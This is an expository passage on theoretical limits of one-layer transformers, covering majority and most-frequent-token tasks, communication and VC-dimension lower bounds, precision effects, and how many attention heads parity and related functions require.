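In the inputs that encode disjointness, the most frequent token makes up only a tiny share of a long input. A token that fills more than half of the input is much easier to find, if we know that one exists. *Forty years of frequent items* (Nelson, 2022) describes an algorithm that Boyer and Moore discovered in 1981, which stores only one candidate and one counter. The counter goes up when the next token matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. When the counter reaches zero, the next token becomes the candidate. Each step down cancels one copy of the candidate against a different token. A token with more than half of the positions can't be cancelled completely, so it is the candidate at the end.

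Alice can run this algorithm on her half, then send Bob the candidate and the counter so he can finish the run. The message takes about log₂ V + log₂ n bits, or about 35 bits for V = 50,000 letters and n = 1,000,000 tokens.

An attention layer can't update a candidate from one token to the next, but it can find the same token by averaging. In *What's Hot and What's Not*, Cormode and Muthukrishnan number the tokens in binary and keep one counter for each digit, plus one for the total. If a token fills more than half of the positions, then the majority value of each digit is that token's digit, so the majorities together give its number. An attention head with equal weights already divides by n, so it doesn't need the total and can use only log₂ V dimensions, rounded up, or 16 for 50,000 tokens.

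For example, let a be 00, b be 01, c be 10 and d be 11. In the input a a b a c a d, two of the seven tokens have a 1 in the first digit and two have a 1 in the second. Both shares are below one half, so the result is 00, which is a. The method can fail if no token has a majority. In a a a c c d d, four of the seven tokens have a 1 in the first digit and two have a 1 in the second, so the result is 10, which is c, although a is more common.

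### A leader with a clear margin

A layer with nearly perpendicular embeddings can find the most frequent token when that token makes up less than half of the input but is well ahead of the others. Suppose its share exceeds every other token's share by at least g. In the nine-token example, g is 4/9 − 2/9 = 2/9.

As in the histogram with fewer dimensions than letters, the inner product of the averaged embeddings with one letter's embedding is that letter's share f plus an error from its overlaps with the other letters' embeddings. If no overlap exceeds J in absolute value, the error is at most J(1 − f), because the other letters' shares add up to 1 − f. Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff (2012) use this inequality in *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation* to recover frequencies from short summaries of databases.

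The errors can lower the leader's estimate and raise another letter's, but together they come to less than 2J. The leader therefore has the highest estimate if J is at most g/2. For random vectors like those in CountAttend, Hoeffding's inequality says that the overlap of a given pair exceeds g/2 in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−dg²/8). There are fewer than V²/2 pairs, so some choice of vectors keeps every overlap within g/2 if V² e^(−dg²/8) ≤ 1, which means

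d ≥ 16 (log V) / g².

A single such set of vectors works for every input with this margin. A language model's output layer scores each possible token by an inner product, so it can find the most frequent token without any hidden units.

For 50,000 tokens, a margin of one half requires 693 dimensions and a margin of one tenth requires 17,312. Below a margin of about 6 per cent, the formula gives more than 50,000 dimensions, so the plain histogram needs fewer. Better vectors can't reduce the number of dimensions d much. Nelson and colleagues cite a theorem by Noga Alon showing that overlaps of at most g/2 require d to be at least of order (log V)/(g² log(1/g)).

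Changing the readout doesn't remove the factor of 1/g², at least if the shares can be arbitrary real numbers. *On Low-Risk Heavy Hitters and Sparse Recovery Schemes* (2017) considers summaries computed by multiplying the list of frequencies by a fixed matrix, as in a head with equal weights. If such a summary must always identify every token with a share of at least ε, and no token with a share below ε/2, the matrix needs on the order of 1/ε² rows. The bound is on dimensions, not bits, so packing several exact counts into one number can still get around it.

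Two players need far less communication. Nelson's survey also describes Misra and Gries's extension of the Boyer–Moore algorithm, which keeps a counter for each of several candidates. With k counters, it never overestimates a count and underestimates it by at most n/k. For a margin of one tenth, 11 counters are enough to rank the most frequent token first, and Alice can send the candidates and their counts in about 400 bits. A communication argument therefore can't show that finding the most frequent token takes close to 17,312 dimensions.

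Random weights can reduce the number of dimensions needed if the layer only has to be right with high probability on each input. Nelson and colleagues point out that a summary called CountMin then needs only order (log V)/g numbers. It assigns each letter at random to one of B buckets and records the share of the input in each bucket. A head can do this with equal weights and one coordinate per bucket. The share in a bucket is always at least the share of any one letter in it. The other letters in the bucket add less than 1/B on average, so they add 2/B or more at most half of the time. Repeating the assignment independently and taking the smallest estimate makes a large error very unlikely. With 50,000 tokens and a margin of one tenth, 23 assignments to 20 buckets keep the chance of naming the wrong letter below 1 per cent. This takes 460 dimensions instead of 17,312. For any fixed choice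 of weights, however, there may still be inputs on which the layer fails.

### The leader's exact count

Identifying the most frequent token doesn't give its exact count. The estimates from nearly perpendicular embeddings can be off by up to Jn tokens, and rounding removes the error only if J is below 1/(2n), which would take far more dimensions than the histogram needs. For a layer that answers at an end token, the exact count remains hard to compute even if one token fills more than half of the input.

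To see this, suppose that Alice holds a subset of k items. She writes the token sᵢ for each item she holds and a blank for each one she doesn't. Bob chooses one item and writes its token k + 2 times. With the end token, the input has 2k + 3 positions, so Bob's token has a majority. Its count is k + 3 if Alice holds the item and k + 2 if she doesn't. For example, if Alice holds items 1 and 3 out of three and Bob chooses item 3, the input is

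s₁ – s₃ s₃ s₃ s₃ s₃ s₃ followed by the end token,

and the top count is 6. If he chooses item 2 instead, it is 5.

Bob can therefore learn any one of Alice's k bits, as in the proof for induction heads. The end token is the same for every input, so the single-message simulation applies. Alice's d + 1 numbers per head must contain at least k bits, so

H(d + 1)p ≥ k,

if p bits are enough for each number. The argument needs only k + 2 different tokens, and extra blanks and extra copies of Bob's token extend it to longer inputs, so the required capacity is again of the order of the smaller of V and n.

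A similar encoding shows that it is hard to check whether a majority exists. Cormode and Muthukrishnan prove that a program must store on the order of V bits to report exactly the tokens whose share exceeds a given threshold. According to the University of Utah lecture notes *Streaming*, a program that reads the input once must store on the order of V or n bits, whichever is smaller, to check for a majority. In an attention layer, the digit method gives the right token whenever one has a majority, but a small layer that answers at an end token can't always tell whether one does.

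## Lower bounds without a limit on precision

The communication limits hold only for finite precision. With exact numbers and an unrestricted readout, even the smallest layer can compute anything. Suppose that the input is a string of n bits x₁, …, xₙ. The input function gives position i the value n·xᵢ/2ⁱ, and a single head with d = 1 and equal weights returns the average of these values,

x₁/2 + x₂/4 + … + xₙ/2ⁿ.

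The binary digits of this number are the input bits. For the input 1011, the head returns 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16, which is 0.1011 in binary. The readout can then compute any function of the n bits.

The output has n binary places, so about n bits of precision are enough, which matches limits of the form Hdp ≥ cn.

### Restricting the readout instead

A proof that a layer can't do a task has to restrict the layer in some way. The communication arguments limit precision but put no limit on the readout. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) often assumes p of order log n, about enough to write down a position in the input. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* assumes lower precision, with rounded activations and attention weights, and lets depth and width grow logarithmically with the input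 length.

The alternative is to allow exact numbers and restrict the readout. Proofs about parity often require the readout to be linear or rational (a ratio of polynomials), as *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) does. A weaker restriction allows any ReLU network of limited size.

Limiting the size works because unpacking a long number takes many units. Let y be the number that encodes the n bits. It is a multiple of 1/2ⁿ, so

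ReLU(2ⁿ(y − 1/2) + 1) − ReLU(2ⁿ(y − 1/2))

is 1 if the first bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting this bit from 2y moves the next one to the front, and the network can repeat the step. It needs about three units for each bit, including one to pass y along, so a network with 3n units can recover the whole input.

### Counting what a small readout can distinguish

The proof that a much smaller readout fails uses the VC dimension, a measure of the variety in a collection of yes-or-no functions. A collection shatters a set of inputs if its functions produce every possible pattern of answers on that set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the collection shatters. For example, the functions "is x at least t?", with one function for each number t, shatter any single number. No function in this collection gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger, so the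 collection can't shatter two numbers and its VC dimension is 1.

*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) applies this idea to function composition. The input lists the values φ(1), …, φ(n) of a function φ, each a number from 1 to n, and the layer has to decide whether φ(φ(1)) = 1. For the list 3, 1, 2, 1, φ(1) is 3 and φ(3) is 2, so the answer is no. If the first entry were 4, the answer would be yes, because φ(4) = 1.

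The proof uses only lists in which the first entry is at least 2 and all others are 1 or 2. The answer comes from an extra position whose token never changes, so the query is always the same. The output of a head is then

(S + S′) / (w + w′),

where w is the exponential of the first entry's score and S is its value vector multiplied by w. The sums over all other entries are w′ and S′.

We can treat S and w as the input of a function and S′ and w′ as its parameters. Each choice of the other n − 1 entries fixes the parameters and produces one yes-or-no function of the first entry. If the layer is always right, this function outputs "yes" for j exactly when entry j is 1. Since the other entries can form any pattern of 1s and 2s, these functions shatter the set of all n − 1 possible first entries, so their VC dimension is at least n − 1.

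A theorem that Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum published in 1995 gives an upper bound. If a function has k real parameters, and t additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons are enough to evaluate it, the VC dimension is at most 4k(t + 2). The exponentials don't count towards t, because the sums already contain them. One head has d + 1 parameters, and a ReLU readout takes about two operations for each of its weights. With H heads and W weights in the readout, a correct layer must therefore satisfy

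H(d + 1)(Hd + W) ≥ cn

for some constant c. Kozachinskiy treats one head and concludes only that d or the size of the readout must grow like some power of n. If the readout has at least one weight for each of the Hd numbers it receives, the inequality means that HdW must be at least of order n. The size of the readout takes the place of p in Hdp.

This is the right order of growth for the lists in the proof, because a head with d = 2 can deliver the first entry as one number and all the others packed into another. A readout of fixed width with about 2n layers can then unpack the entries one at a time and keep the one that the first entry selects.

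For real layers, the inequality is much weaker than the communication limit. At 16 bits, the one-message protocol shows that a layer of GPT-3's size fails on some list of about 200,000 entries. With exact numbers, the same layer has k = 96 × 129 = 12,384 parameters, and its 49,152 hidden units need about 1.2 billion operations. The VC argument therefore does not rule out success on lists of up to about 60 trillion entries.

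### Which limits survive exact numbers

Kozachinskiy's other task, SUM2, is to decide whether two numbers in a list add up to 0. As in triple matching, the players can choose their numbers so that two of them add up to 0 if and only if the players share at least one of n/2 items. If Alice holds only item i, the answer is "yes" exactly when Bob holds it too. Bob's subsets therefore shatter Alice's n/2 one-item subsets, so the VC dimension is at least n/2.

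The same step works for the encoding Yehudai and colleagues use for the most frequent element task. So a one-layer transformer with exact numbers needs HdW to be at least of order V or n, whichever is smaller. Packing all V counts into one number doesn't help unless the readout is large enough to unpack them.

By contrast, palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, are easy to recognise with exact numbers. If Alice and Bob each hold half of the string, they need n/2 bits to check this, because they have to decide whether one half equals the other reversed. A head with d = 1 can treat the first half and the reversed second half as binary numbers and return their difference up to scale. For 101001, the numbers are 101 and 100, or 5 and 4, so the difference is not 0 and the string isn't a palindrome. Two ReLU units can check whether the output is 0. Kozachinskiy gives a decimal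 version of this construction, in which numbers of order n bits are enough.

Equality and disjointness both require a linear number of bits of communication, but their VC dimensions differ greatly. The VC dimension of equality is 1 because no string of Bob's can equal two different strings of Alice's. For disjointness on n items, it is n.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) turned this method into a general theorem. Suppose the positions of a function's input are divided into two groups. Each way to fill one group gives a yes-or-no function of the other group. The splitting VC dimension is the largest VC dimension that the resulting family of functions has under any division.

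Their example is (x₁ AND x₂) XOR (x₃ AND x₄), where XOR is 1 if exactly one side is 1. With x₂ and x₄ as the parameters, the function equals x₂ on the input x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0 and equals x₄ on the input x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1. The parameters can therefore produce all four output patterns on these two inputs, so the splitting VC dimension is at least 2. It is exactly 2 because shattering three inputs would take eight parameter settings, and any division of the variables that leaves at least three inputs has at most four settings.

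The theorem covers any number of heads. If a one-layer transformer computes a function with exact numbers, then d, H or the size of the readout must be at least some fixed power of the function's splitting VC dimension. Kozachinskiy and colleagues apply it to function composition with two different functions, to triple matching, and to a task they call binary relation composition. The input to this last task is two square tables A and B of 0s and 1s, with one token for each pair (i, j), and the token has to determine whether some k has both Aᵢₖ = 1 and Bₖⱼ = 1. For example, if both tables record which researchers have written a paper together, the token determines whether i and j have a common co-author. With n tokens the tables have √n rows, and one row of A and one column of B can encode disjointness on √n − 1 items.

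The method gives no useful lower bound for parity, because parity's splitting VC dimension is only 1. However we divide the positions into inputs and parameters, the parameters affect the answer only through their own parity, so they produce just two functions. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a fixed-size layer with exact numbers still can't compute parity, by measuring how often flipping one input bit changes the answer.

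### Attention over pairs of positions

Sanford and colleagues had already shown that a head which scores triples of positions can solve triple matching. The cost is high, since each of the n outputs requires a sum over n² pairs, or n³ terms in total. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' Strassen attention also averages over pairs, but it builds the score for positions i, j and k from ordinary dot products,

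fᵢ·gⱼ + gⱼ·hₖ + hₖ·fᵢ,

where f, g and h are three learned vectors for each position. The exponential of this sum is a product of three factors, each of which depends on only two positions. The sums over j and k are therefore entries in a product of three n × n matrices. Fast matrix multiplication, which Volker Strassen discovered in 1969, can compute such products in about n^2.372 steps.

Pairwise terms are enough for triple matching because a square expands into products of at most two numbers. To find j and k such that xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = M, a head can use the score

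−(xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ − M)²

multiplied by a large constant, so that nearly all the weight falls on the pair closest to a match. Another head does the same for 2M, and the readout checks whether either pair is an exact match. For function composition, let positions 1 to n hold the values of g, let the next n hold the values of h, and let the last token hold x. The score

−(x − j)² − (g(j) − (k − n))²

is 0 only if j = x and k = n + g(x), and position k then holds h(g(x)). A single layer of constant size also solves binary relation composition. It solves a harder variant too, in which the two co-authors must be different people from the same university.

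Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained one-layer models on simplified versions of the four tasks. Only Strassen attention and the triple-scoring head reached high accuracy on all of them, and Strassen attention took less time to train. The function composition inputs had at most 30 entries, and the standard model had one head with d = 16. The theorem does not rule out success at that size, so standard attention's weaker results are evidence about training.

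### What one more bit buys

*Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) studies precision itself, because engineers often round the numbers in a trained model to 8 or even 4 bits to save memory and time, which is called quantization. One head with values of dimension 1 must decide whether two strings of m bits are equal. Alice holds the first string and Bob the second. Alice sends Bob two numbers of p bits each, her weighted sum and her total weight. Bob continues both sums where she stopped, so he makes the same rounding errors as the layer. Equality takes m bits of communication, so 2p must be at least m.

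This limit is exact for fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced. For every p, Chakrabarti and colleagues construct a layer that compares strings of 2p − 1 bits with p bits of precision, and their limit shows that p − 1 bits aren't enough. Each extra bit of precision lets the layer compare strings that are two bits longer. The result assumes that the first string, read as a binary number, is never larger than the second. The communication limit still holds under this condition, because if two different strings produced the same message, Bob would answer wrongly for one of them when he holds the larger one.

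The construction compares the first p bits of two strings in the numerator of the softmax and the other p − 1 bits in the denominator. Suppose p = 5, so that a sign and four digits allow numbers up to 15, and both strings are 10110 0110. The numerator is the difference of the first parts plus 1, so it is 1 if they are equal and at most 0 if the second string's part is larger. In the denominator, the first string contributes the complement of 0110, which is 1001 or 9, and the second contributes 0110 or 6, for a total of 15. If the second string ended in 0111 instead, the sum would be 16, which overflows to infinity and makes the output 0. The output is therefore positive only if the strings are equal. Repeated first bits and extra tokens keep the partial sums of the numerator within range.

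Floating-point numbers make the construction harder. The best softmax attention layer that Chakrabarti and colleagues found needs about m/2 + log₂(m/2) bits, slightly more than the limit of m/2. Linear attention adds up the scored values without exponentials or division. In this case, Alice sends only one number, and Chakrabarti and colleagues prove an exact threshold at p = m.

With more heads and dimensions, the requirement is H(d + 1)p ≥ m. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with two heads and d = 4 that compared strings of 15 to 100 bits almost perfectly at 32-bit precision. Rounding to fewer bits reduced the accuracy, but the drop doesn't follow the formula closely. At 8 bits, the formula rules out a perfect layer for 100-bit strings, yet the average accuracy was still 94 per cent. At 4 bits, it rules out a perfect layer for 50-bit strings but not for 15-bit strings,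 yet the accuracy was 74 per cent on the 50-bit strings and 72 per cent on the 15-bit strings. Rounding a trained model evidently loses accuracy that better weights could preserve. Further training at low precision raised the 72 per cent only to 78.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a layer with a linear readout stops gaining from more precision at some finite point. Each input gives one polynomial inequality in the values and the exponentials of the scores, which holds when the layer answers correctly. If this finite list of inequalities has a solution, it also has one with a bounded number of digits. Any function of n bits that H heads can compute with exact numbers can therefore be computed with finite precision and at most 2H + 1 dimensions. The bound on the precision is exponential in Hn log(H + 1), so it doesn't show that a practical number of digits is enough.

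## Majority, exact counts and parity: how many heads are needed

One attention layer with a linear readout needs n heads to compute the parity of n bits, but only one head to compute their majority. Neither communication complexity nor the splitting VC dimension gives a useful lower bound on the layer's size for parity. Two players can compute parity by exchanging one bit, while majority takes them about log₂ n bits.

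The difference comes from the weighted average inside each head. The input is n bits x₁, …, xₙ followed by an end token that is the same for every input, and the layer's output is read at the end token. The length n is fixed and the tokens carry their positions. The readout adds the head outputs with fixed weights and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. The head complexity of a yes-or-no function is the smallest number of heads that can compute it this way, with no limit on d or p.

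### Each head is a ratio of two affine functions

The end token's query never changes. Before normalisation, the bit at position i therefore has one of only two weights, aᵢ if it is 0 and bᵢ if it is 1, and the formula aᵢ + (bᵢ − aᵢ)xᵢ gives the right one in both cases. Adding these weights and the constant weight of the end token gives the softmax denominator

D(x) = r₀ + r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ

for some fixed numbers r₀ to rₙ. A function of this form, a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits, is affine. The numerator N(x) is affine too, because the value at each position depends on a single bit and the linear readout reduces it to one number. Each head therefore contributes N(x)/D(x) to the sum. D(x) is always positive because it is a sum of exponentials. The dimension d has dropped out, since a linear readout gets only one number from each head however wide the value vectors are.

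One head with threshold θ answers yes when N(x)/D(x) > θ, or equivalently when N(x) − θD(x) > 0. The left-hand side is affine, so a single head can compute only linear threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* that one head can compute all of them. For any affine function L, they choose the weights and values so that the head returns L divided by one plus the number of 1s, which has the same sign as L.

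Majority, OR, AND and "at least k ones" are all linear threshold functions. With two symbols, the difference between their counts determines which is more common, whereas the most frequent token in a large vocabulary of size V depends on V counts.

One head can also compare two binary numbers. If each half of the input is a number, the first is larger exactly when a weighted sum of the bits is positive, with powers of two as the weights for the first half and their negatives for the second. The players need n/2 bits, because the inputs with two equal halves form a fooling set. These inputs all have the answer no, and swapping the second halves of any two of them produces an input whose first half is larger. The capacity limit therefore requires the head to compute with numbers whose length in bits grows in proportion to n.

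Parity of two bits is not a linear threshold function. Every affine function L satisfies

L(0,0) + L(1,1) = L(0,1) + L(1,0),

but parity would need both terms on the right to be positive and neither term on the left to be. Viswanathan (2026), in *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR?*, showed that one head therefore fails at any dimension and that two heads are enough. The question came from a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, a linear readout could barely recover parity from any single head of that model, but recovered it almost perfectly from all the heads together.

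### Why k heads cannot compute the parity of k + 1 bits

With two heads, the layer answers yes when N₁/D₁ + N₂/D₂ > θ. Multiplying both sides by D₁D₂, which is positive, turns this into

N₁D₂ + N₂D₁ − θD₁D₂ > 0.

Every term is a product of two affine functions, so the left-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most two in the bits. Similarly, H heads give a polynomial of degree at most H whose sign is the layer's answer. The threshold degree of a function is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the function's answers, so head complexity is at least the threshold degree. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that the threshold degree of parity is n.

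In their paper on head complexity, Rajaraman and colleagues give a short, self-contained proof of the limit for parity. If k heads could compute the parity of k + 1 bits, clearing the denominators would give a polynomial F that is positive when the number of 1s is odd and zero or negative when it is even. If we add up F over all 2ᵏ⁺¹ inputs, with a plus sign for the odd ones and a minus sign for the even ones, no term is negative and the odd inputs contribute positive terms, so the total is positive.

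But the total must also be zero. F is a sum of products, each with k factors, one for each head. Each factor is the numerator or denominator of its head, or a constant multiple of it, so it is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one bit. Multiplying out gives products that each depend on at most k bits. There are k + 1 bits, so each product is independent of at least one of them. We pair the inputs that differ only in that bit. The product has the same value for both, but one input has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number, so their contributions cancel. Every product therefore contributes zero, so the total is zero, contradicting the assumption.

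The proof places no limit on the size or precision of any vector, so increasing either cannot make up for having too few heads. It also allows each token's vector to depend on the bit and the position in any way. A GPT-3 layer has 96 heads, so with a linear readout it could not compute the parity of 97 bits.

The argument carries over to tasks that contain parity. Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026), in *Two (narrow) heads are better than (an arbitrarily wide) one*, had already studied how many heads a task needs. In their endpoint selection problem, the input contains two tokens and a selector that determines whether the layer must output the first or the second. If the tokens are 0 and 1, in either order, the correct output is the parity of the selector and a bit that encodes the order, so one head cannot solve the task. Rajaraman and colleagues extend the task to selection by the parity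 of k bits, which takes exactly k + 1 heads. They also show that following a chain of k + 1 look-ups, a longer version of the induction heads task, takes at least k + 1 heads.

If only k of the n bits matter, k heads are enough at any input length, because each head can give the other positions negligible weight. But the heads have to find those k positions. *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* (2025) compares trained attention heads with heads frozen before training, so that only the readout is learned. With frozen heads, either the number of heads or the size of the readout's weights must grow polynomially with n, whereas trained attention can do the task with about k parameters.

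### Count how often the answer changes

Parity, majority and "exactly k ones" all depend only on c, the number of 1s in the input. The head complexity of any such function is exactly the number of times its value changes as c rises from 0 to n.

As the number of 1s among n bits rises from 0 to n, the answer to the majority question changes once, so majority needs one head. The answer to "exactly k ones" changes from no to yes and back, so it needs two heads, unless k is 0 or n, when it needs one. "Between a third and two thirds of the bits are 1s" also needs two. The answer to "the number of 1s is divisible by three" changes twice in every three steps, so it needs six heads for nine bits. Parity changes at every step, so it needs n heads.

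Hsu and Xu proved the rule for layers without position information (*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, 2026). Viswanathan and colleagues independently proved that adding position vectors to the tokens doesn't reduce the number of heads needed.

The lower bound comes from averaging the polynomial that H heads produce over all orderings of the bits. The correct answer depends only on c, so the averaged polynomial still has the right sign on every input. It is also a polynomial in c alone, of degree at most H. With three bits, for example, the average of x₁x₂ is c(c − 1)/6. Wherever the answer changes between two neighbouring values of c, the polynomial changes sign, so it has a root between them. A polynomial of degree at most H has at most H roots, so the answer can change at most H times.

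The upper bound reverses these steps. If the answer changes H times, choose a polynomial P of degree H with a root halfway between the two counts at each change, so that its sign always matches the answer. Then divide P(c) by (c + s₁)(c + s₂)…(c + s_H), where s₁ to s_H are different positive numbers. This product is positive, so the sign stays the same. By the method of partial fractions, the quotient equals

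e₀ + e₁/(c + s₁) + … + e_H/(c + s_H)

for some constants e₀ to e_H. Each fraction is a constant over an affine function of the bits, which one head can return, and the constant e₀ goes into the threshold.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, derived the proofs in Viswanathan and colleagues' paper. In the recorded run, it worked for about nine and a half hours from a written description of the problem, without web search or help. It later wrote versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The human authors posed the question and checked that the formal statements matched the intended claims.

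### Parity of two bits with two heads

For two bits, Rajaraman and colleagues' version of the construction uses the roots 0.5 and 1.5 and the denominators c + 1 and c + 2. The score is

(c − 0.5)(c − 1.5) / ((c + 1)(c + 2)) = 1 + 3.75/(c + 1) − 8.75/(c + 2),

and it is positive when the number of 1s is even.

The first head gives each 0 the weight 1/2 and each 1 the weight 3/2, so the two weights add up to c + 1. The values are 3.75 for a 0 and 1.25 for a 1, so weight times value is 1.875 for either bit and the numerator is always 3.75. The second head uses the weights 1 and 2 and the values −4.375 and −2.1875. Both heads give the end token negligible weight.

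| Number of 1s | First head | Second head | Score, including the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | −4.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −2.188 | 0.063 |

The signs are right, but the margins are small. When c = 1, the heads return about 2 and 3, and rounding each to one decimal place would give 1 + 1.9 − 2.9 = 0 and lose the answer.

The margins shrink quickly as inputs get longer. With ten bits and the denominators c + 1 to c + 10, the score with the smallest magnitude is about 0.00000003, at c = 7, where the largest head output is about 700,000. Computing a score that small from outputs that large takes about 45 bits of precision, and a standard 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant bits. So although n heads can compute the parity of n bits in principle, this construction would fail in 32-bit arithmetic at n = 10.

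Other weights give much better margins for two bits. Suppose the first head weights a 1 a hundred times as much as a 0, the second head does the opposite, and both use the bit itself as its value. The first head is then nearly an OR, with outputs 0, 0.99 and 1 for c = 0, 1 and 2, and the second is nearly an AND, with outputs 0, 0.01 and 1. The first minus the second is 0, 0.98 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 has a margin of at least 0.48. This doesn't extend directly to more bits, because without position information a head with extreme weights can detect only whether any 1s, or any 0s, are present, not an intermediate count.

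Hsu and Xu study the same pair of heads with larger alphabets. In a list of whole numbers, the maximum plays the role of OR and the minimum that of AND. One head can find either with about 8 log M dimensions, where M is the largest possible number and log is the natural logarithm, by giving nearly all of its weight to the largest or smallest number in the list. But a single head from which linear readouts can recover both must satisfy

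d(1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min(√M, n/2)

up to rounding, where ℓ is the greatest length of a value vector and p counts the binary places of its entries. For numbers up to a trillion and lists of more than two million, the left-hand side must be at least about a million. Two separate heads need only 222 dimensions each, with every entry +1 or −1. The limit arises because a head that favours large numbers in its weights drowns out the smallest one, and a head that favours small numbers drowns out the largest. In any long enough sequence of weights, there is a long stretch, possibly with gaps, that only rises or only falls, so one of the two problems always occurs.

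### Functions that depend on more than the count

The partial-fraction construction also works when c is replaced by any weighted sum t of the bits, because t + s is still affine in the bits and is always positive if s is large enough. The construction then uses one head for each time the answer changes as t increases through its possible values.

To check whether the two halves of the input are equal, let t be the difference between the binary numbers they represent, as in the construction for palindromes. The answer is yes only at t = 0, so it changes twice as t increases, and two heads are enough. One head is too few because equality on two bits is the opposite of parity. Equality therefore needs only two heads even though it is hard for the players, but the layer again needs high precision.

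Viswanathan and colleagues use the sum t = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + …, which has a different value for each of the 2ⁿ inputs. As t increases, the answer can change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, so 2ⁿ − 1 heads can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits.

Almost all functions need close to that many heads. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this by bounding the number of functions a layer with H heads can compute. Each head depends on only 4n + 2 numbers: a weight and a value for each possible bit at each position, and one of each for the end token. The layer's answers on all 2ⁿ inputs are then the signs of 2ⁿ polynomials in about 4Hn variables. By a theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968, m polynomials of degree g in v variables can produce at most (Cgm/v)ᵛ different patterns of plus and minus signs, where C is a constant and m is at least v. Here the bound is about 2 to the power of a constant times Hn².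 There are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ functions, so nearly all of them need H to be at least of order 2ⁿ/n². This counting argument doesn't identify any particular function, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open the problem of naming a natural one that needs exponentially many heads.

For functions of the count, threshold degree equals head complexity, but in general it can be lower. Viswanathan and colleagues give an example with ten bits, in two groups of five. Write each bit as a sign, +1 or −1, and call the groups s₁, …, s₅ and t₁, …, t₅. The answer is yes when

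(s₁ + … + s₅)(t₁ + … + t₅) − 3(s₁t₁ + … + s₅t₅)

is positive. This polynomial has degree two and is never 0, so the threshold degree is at most two, but two heads can't compute the function. They would produce a sum of two products of affine functions. The coefficients of the terms sᵢtⱼ in such a sum form a 5 × 5 table of rank at most four, since each product contributes at most two to the rank. If all the t's are +1 except tⱼ, however, the polynomial above equals 6sⱼ, so the answer depends only on the single sign sⱼ. Any polynomial whose sign matches in all five of these cases must have a table of rank five.

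Set disjointness shows that the gap between threshold degree and the number of heads can be much larger. Let Alice's and Bob's halves of the input each represent a set drawn from m = n/2 possible items. The sets share an item exactly when a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ exceeds 1/2, so the threshold degree is at most two. Bob's half affects each head only through two sums, one in the numerator and one in the denominator, so with H heads the answers on Alice's m one-item sets are the signs of m polynomials of degree at most H in 2H variables. By Warren's theorem, these polynomials have at most (Cm/2)²ᴴ sign patterns, for a constant C. But as in the VC argument, Bob's sets produce all 2ᵐ possible patterns, so H must be at least of order n/log n.

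This is close to the best possible, because n/2 heads can solve the problem. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a head that returns nearly 1 if all the bits in a chosen group are 1s and nearly 0 otherwise. Each item gets one such head, which checks its two bits, and the readout only has to test whether the heads' outputs sum to more than 1/2.

### Stronger readouts

These counts assume a linear readout. A feed-forward network that grows with n can compute parity from a single head. With equal weights, the head returns the fraction c/n, and a network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units can turn this into a zigzag that is positive at every odd count and negative at every even one. A GPT-3 layer has 49,152 hidden units, enough for inputs of up to that many bits.

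A deeper network needs far fewer units. The function

T(y) = 2 ReLU(y) − 4 ReLU(y − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 as y goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as y goes on to 1. Start with c/8 for an input of eight bits and apply T three times. For c = 3 the results are 3/4, 1/2 and 1, and for c = 6 they are 1/2, 1 and 0. The final number is always 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. With 20 rounds, the same method handles a million bits with only 40 hidden units.

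The number of heads needed therefore depends on the readout's complexity, which Hsu and Xu measure by polynomial degree. If the readout is the sign of a polynomial of degree g in the outputs of H heads, clearing the denominators leaves a polynomial of degree at most Hg in the bits, so computing the parity of n bits requires Hg ≥ n. They also show that parity can be computed with any H and g that satisfy this condition, using few dimensions. For 12 bits, for example, three heads and a polynomial of degree four are enough.

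Hsu allows the readout to be a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most g and proves that parity requires Hg ≥ n/4. Hsu's model has no end token, and the layer answers at the last bit. The query then depends on that bit, which gives each head's numerator and denominator degree two and weakens the bound. We can improve the bound by considering only inputs whose last bit is 0, which makes the query constant. The layer must still compute the parity of the other n − 1 bits. The sign of a ratio is the sign of the product of its two polynomials, which here has degree at most 2Hg, so Hg must be at least (n − 1)/2.

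One head with a ratio of degree n/2 (for even n) comes within one half of this limit. The numerator and denominator each have n/2 roots, which can alternate in the gaps between consecutive counts, so that the ratio changes sign each time the count rises by one. For two bits, the ratio (c − 0.5)/(c − 1.5) equals 1/3, −1 and 3 at c = 0, 1 and 2.

Hsu then extends the bound to ReLU readouts by replacing the network with a ratio of polynomials that is close to it, as Telgarsky's 2017 theorem allows. The network has l layers of at most w units each, the weights of each unit add up to at most 1 in absolute value, and the head outputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the depth is constant and the score clears the threshold by a margin that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. Then

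H·wˡ ≥ n / (log n)^O(l),

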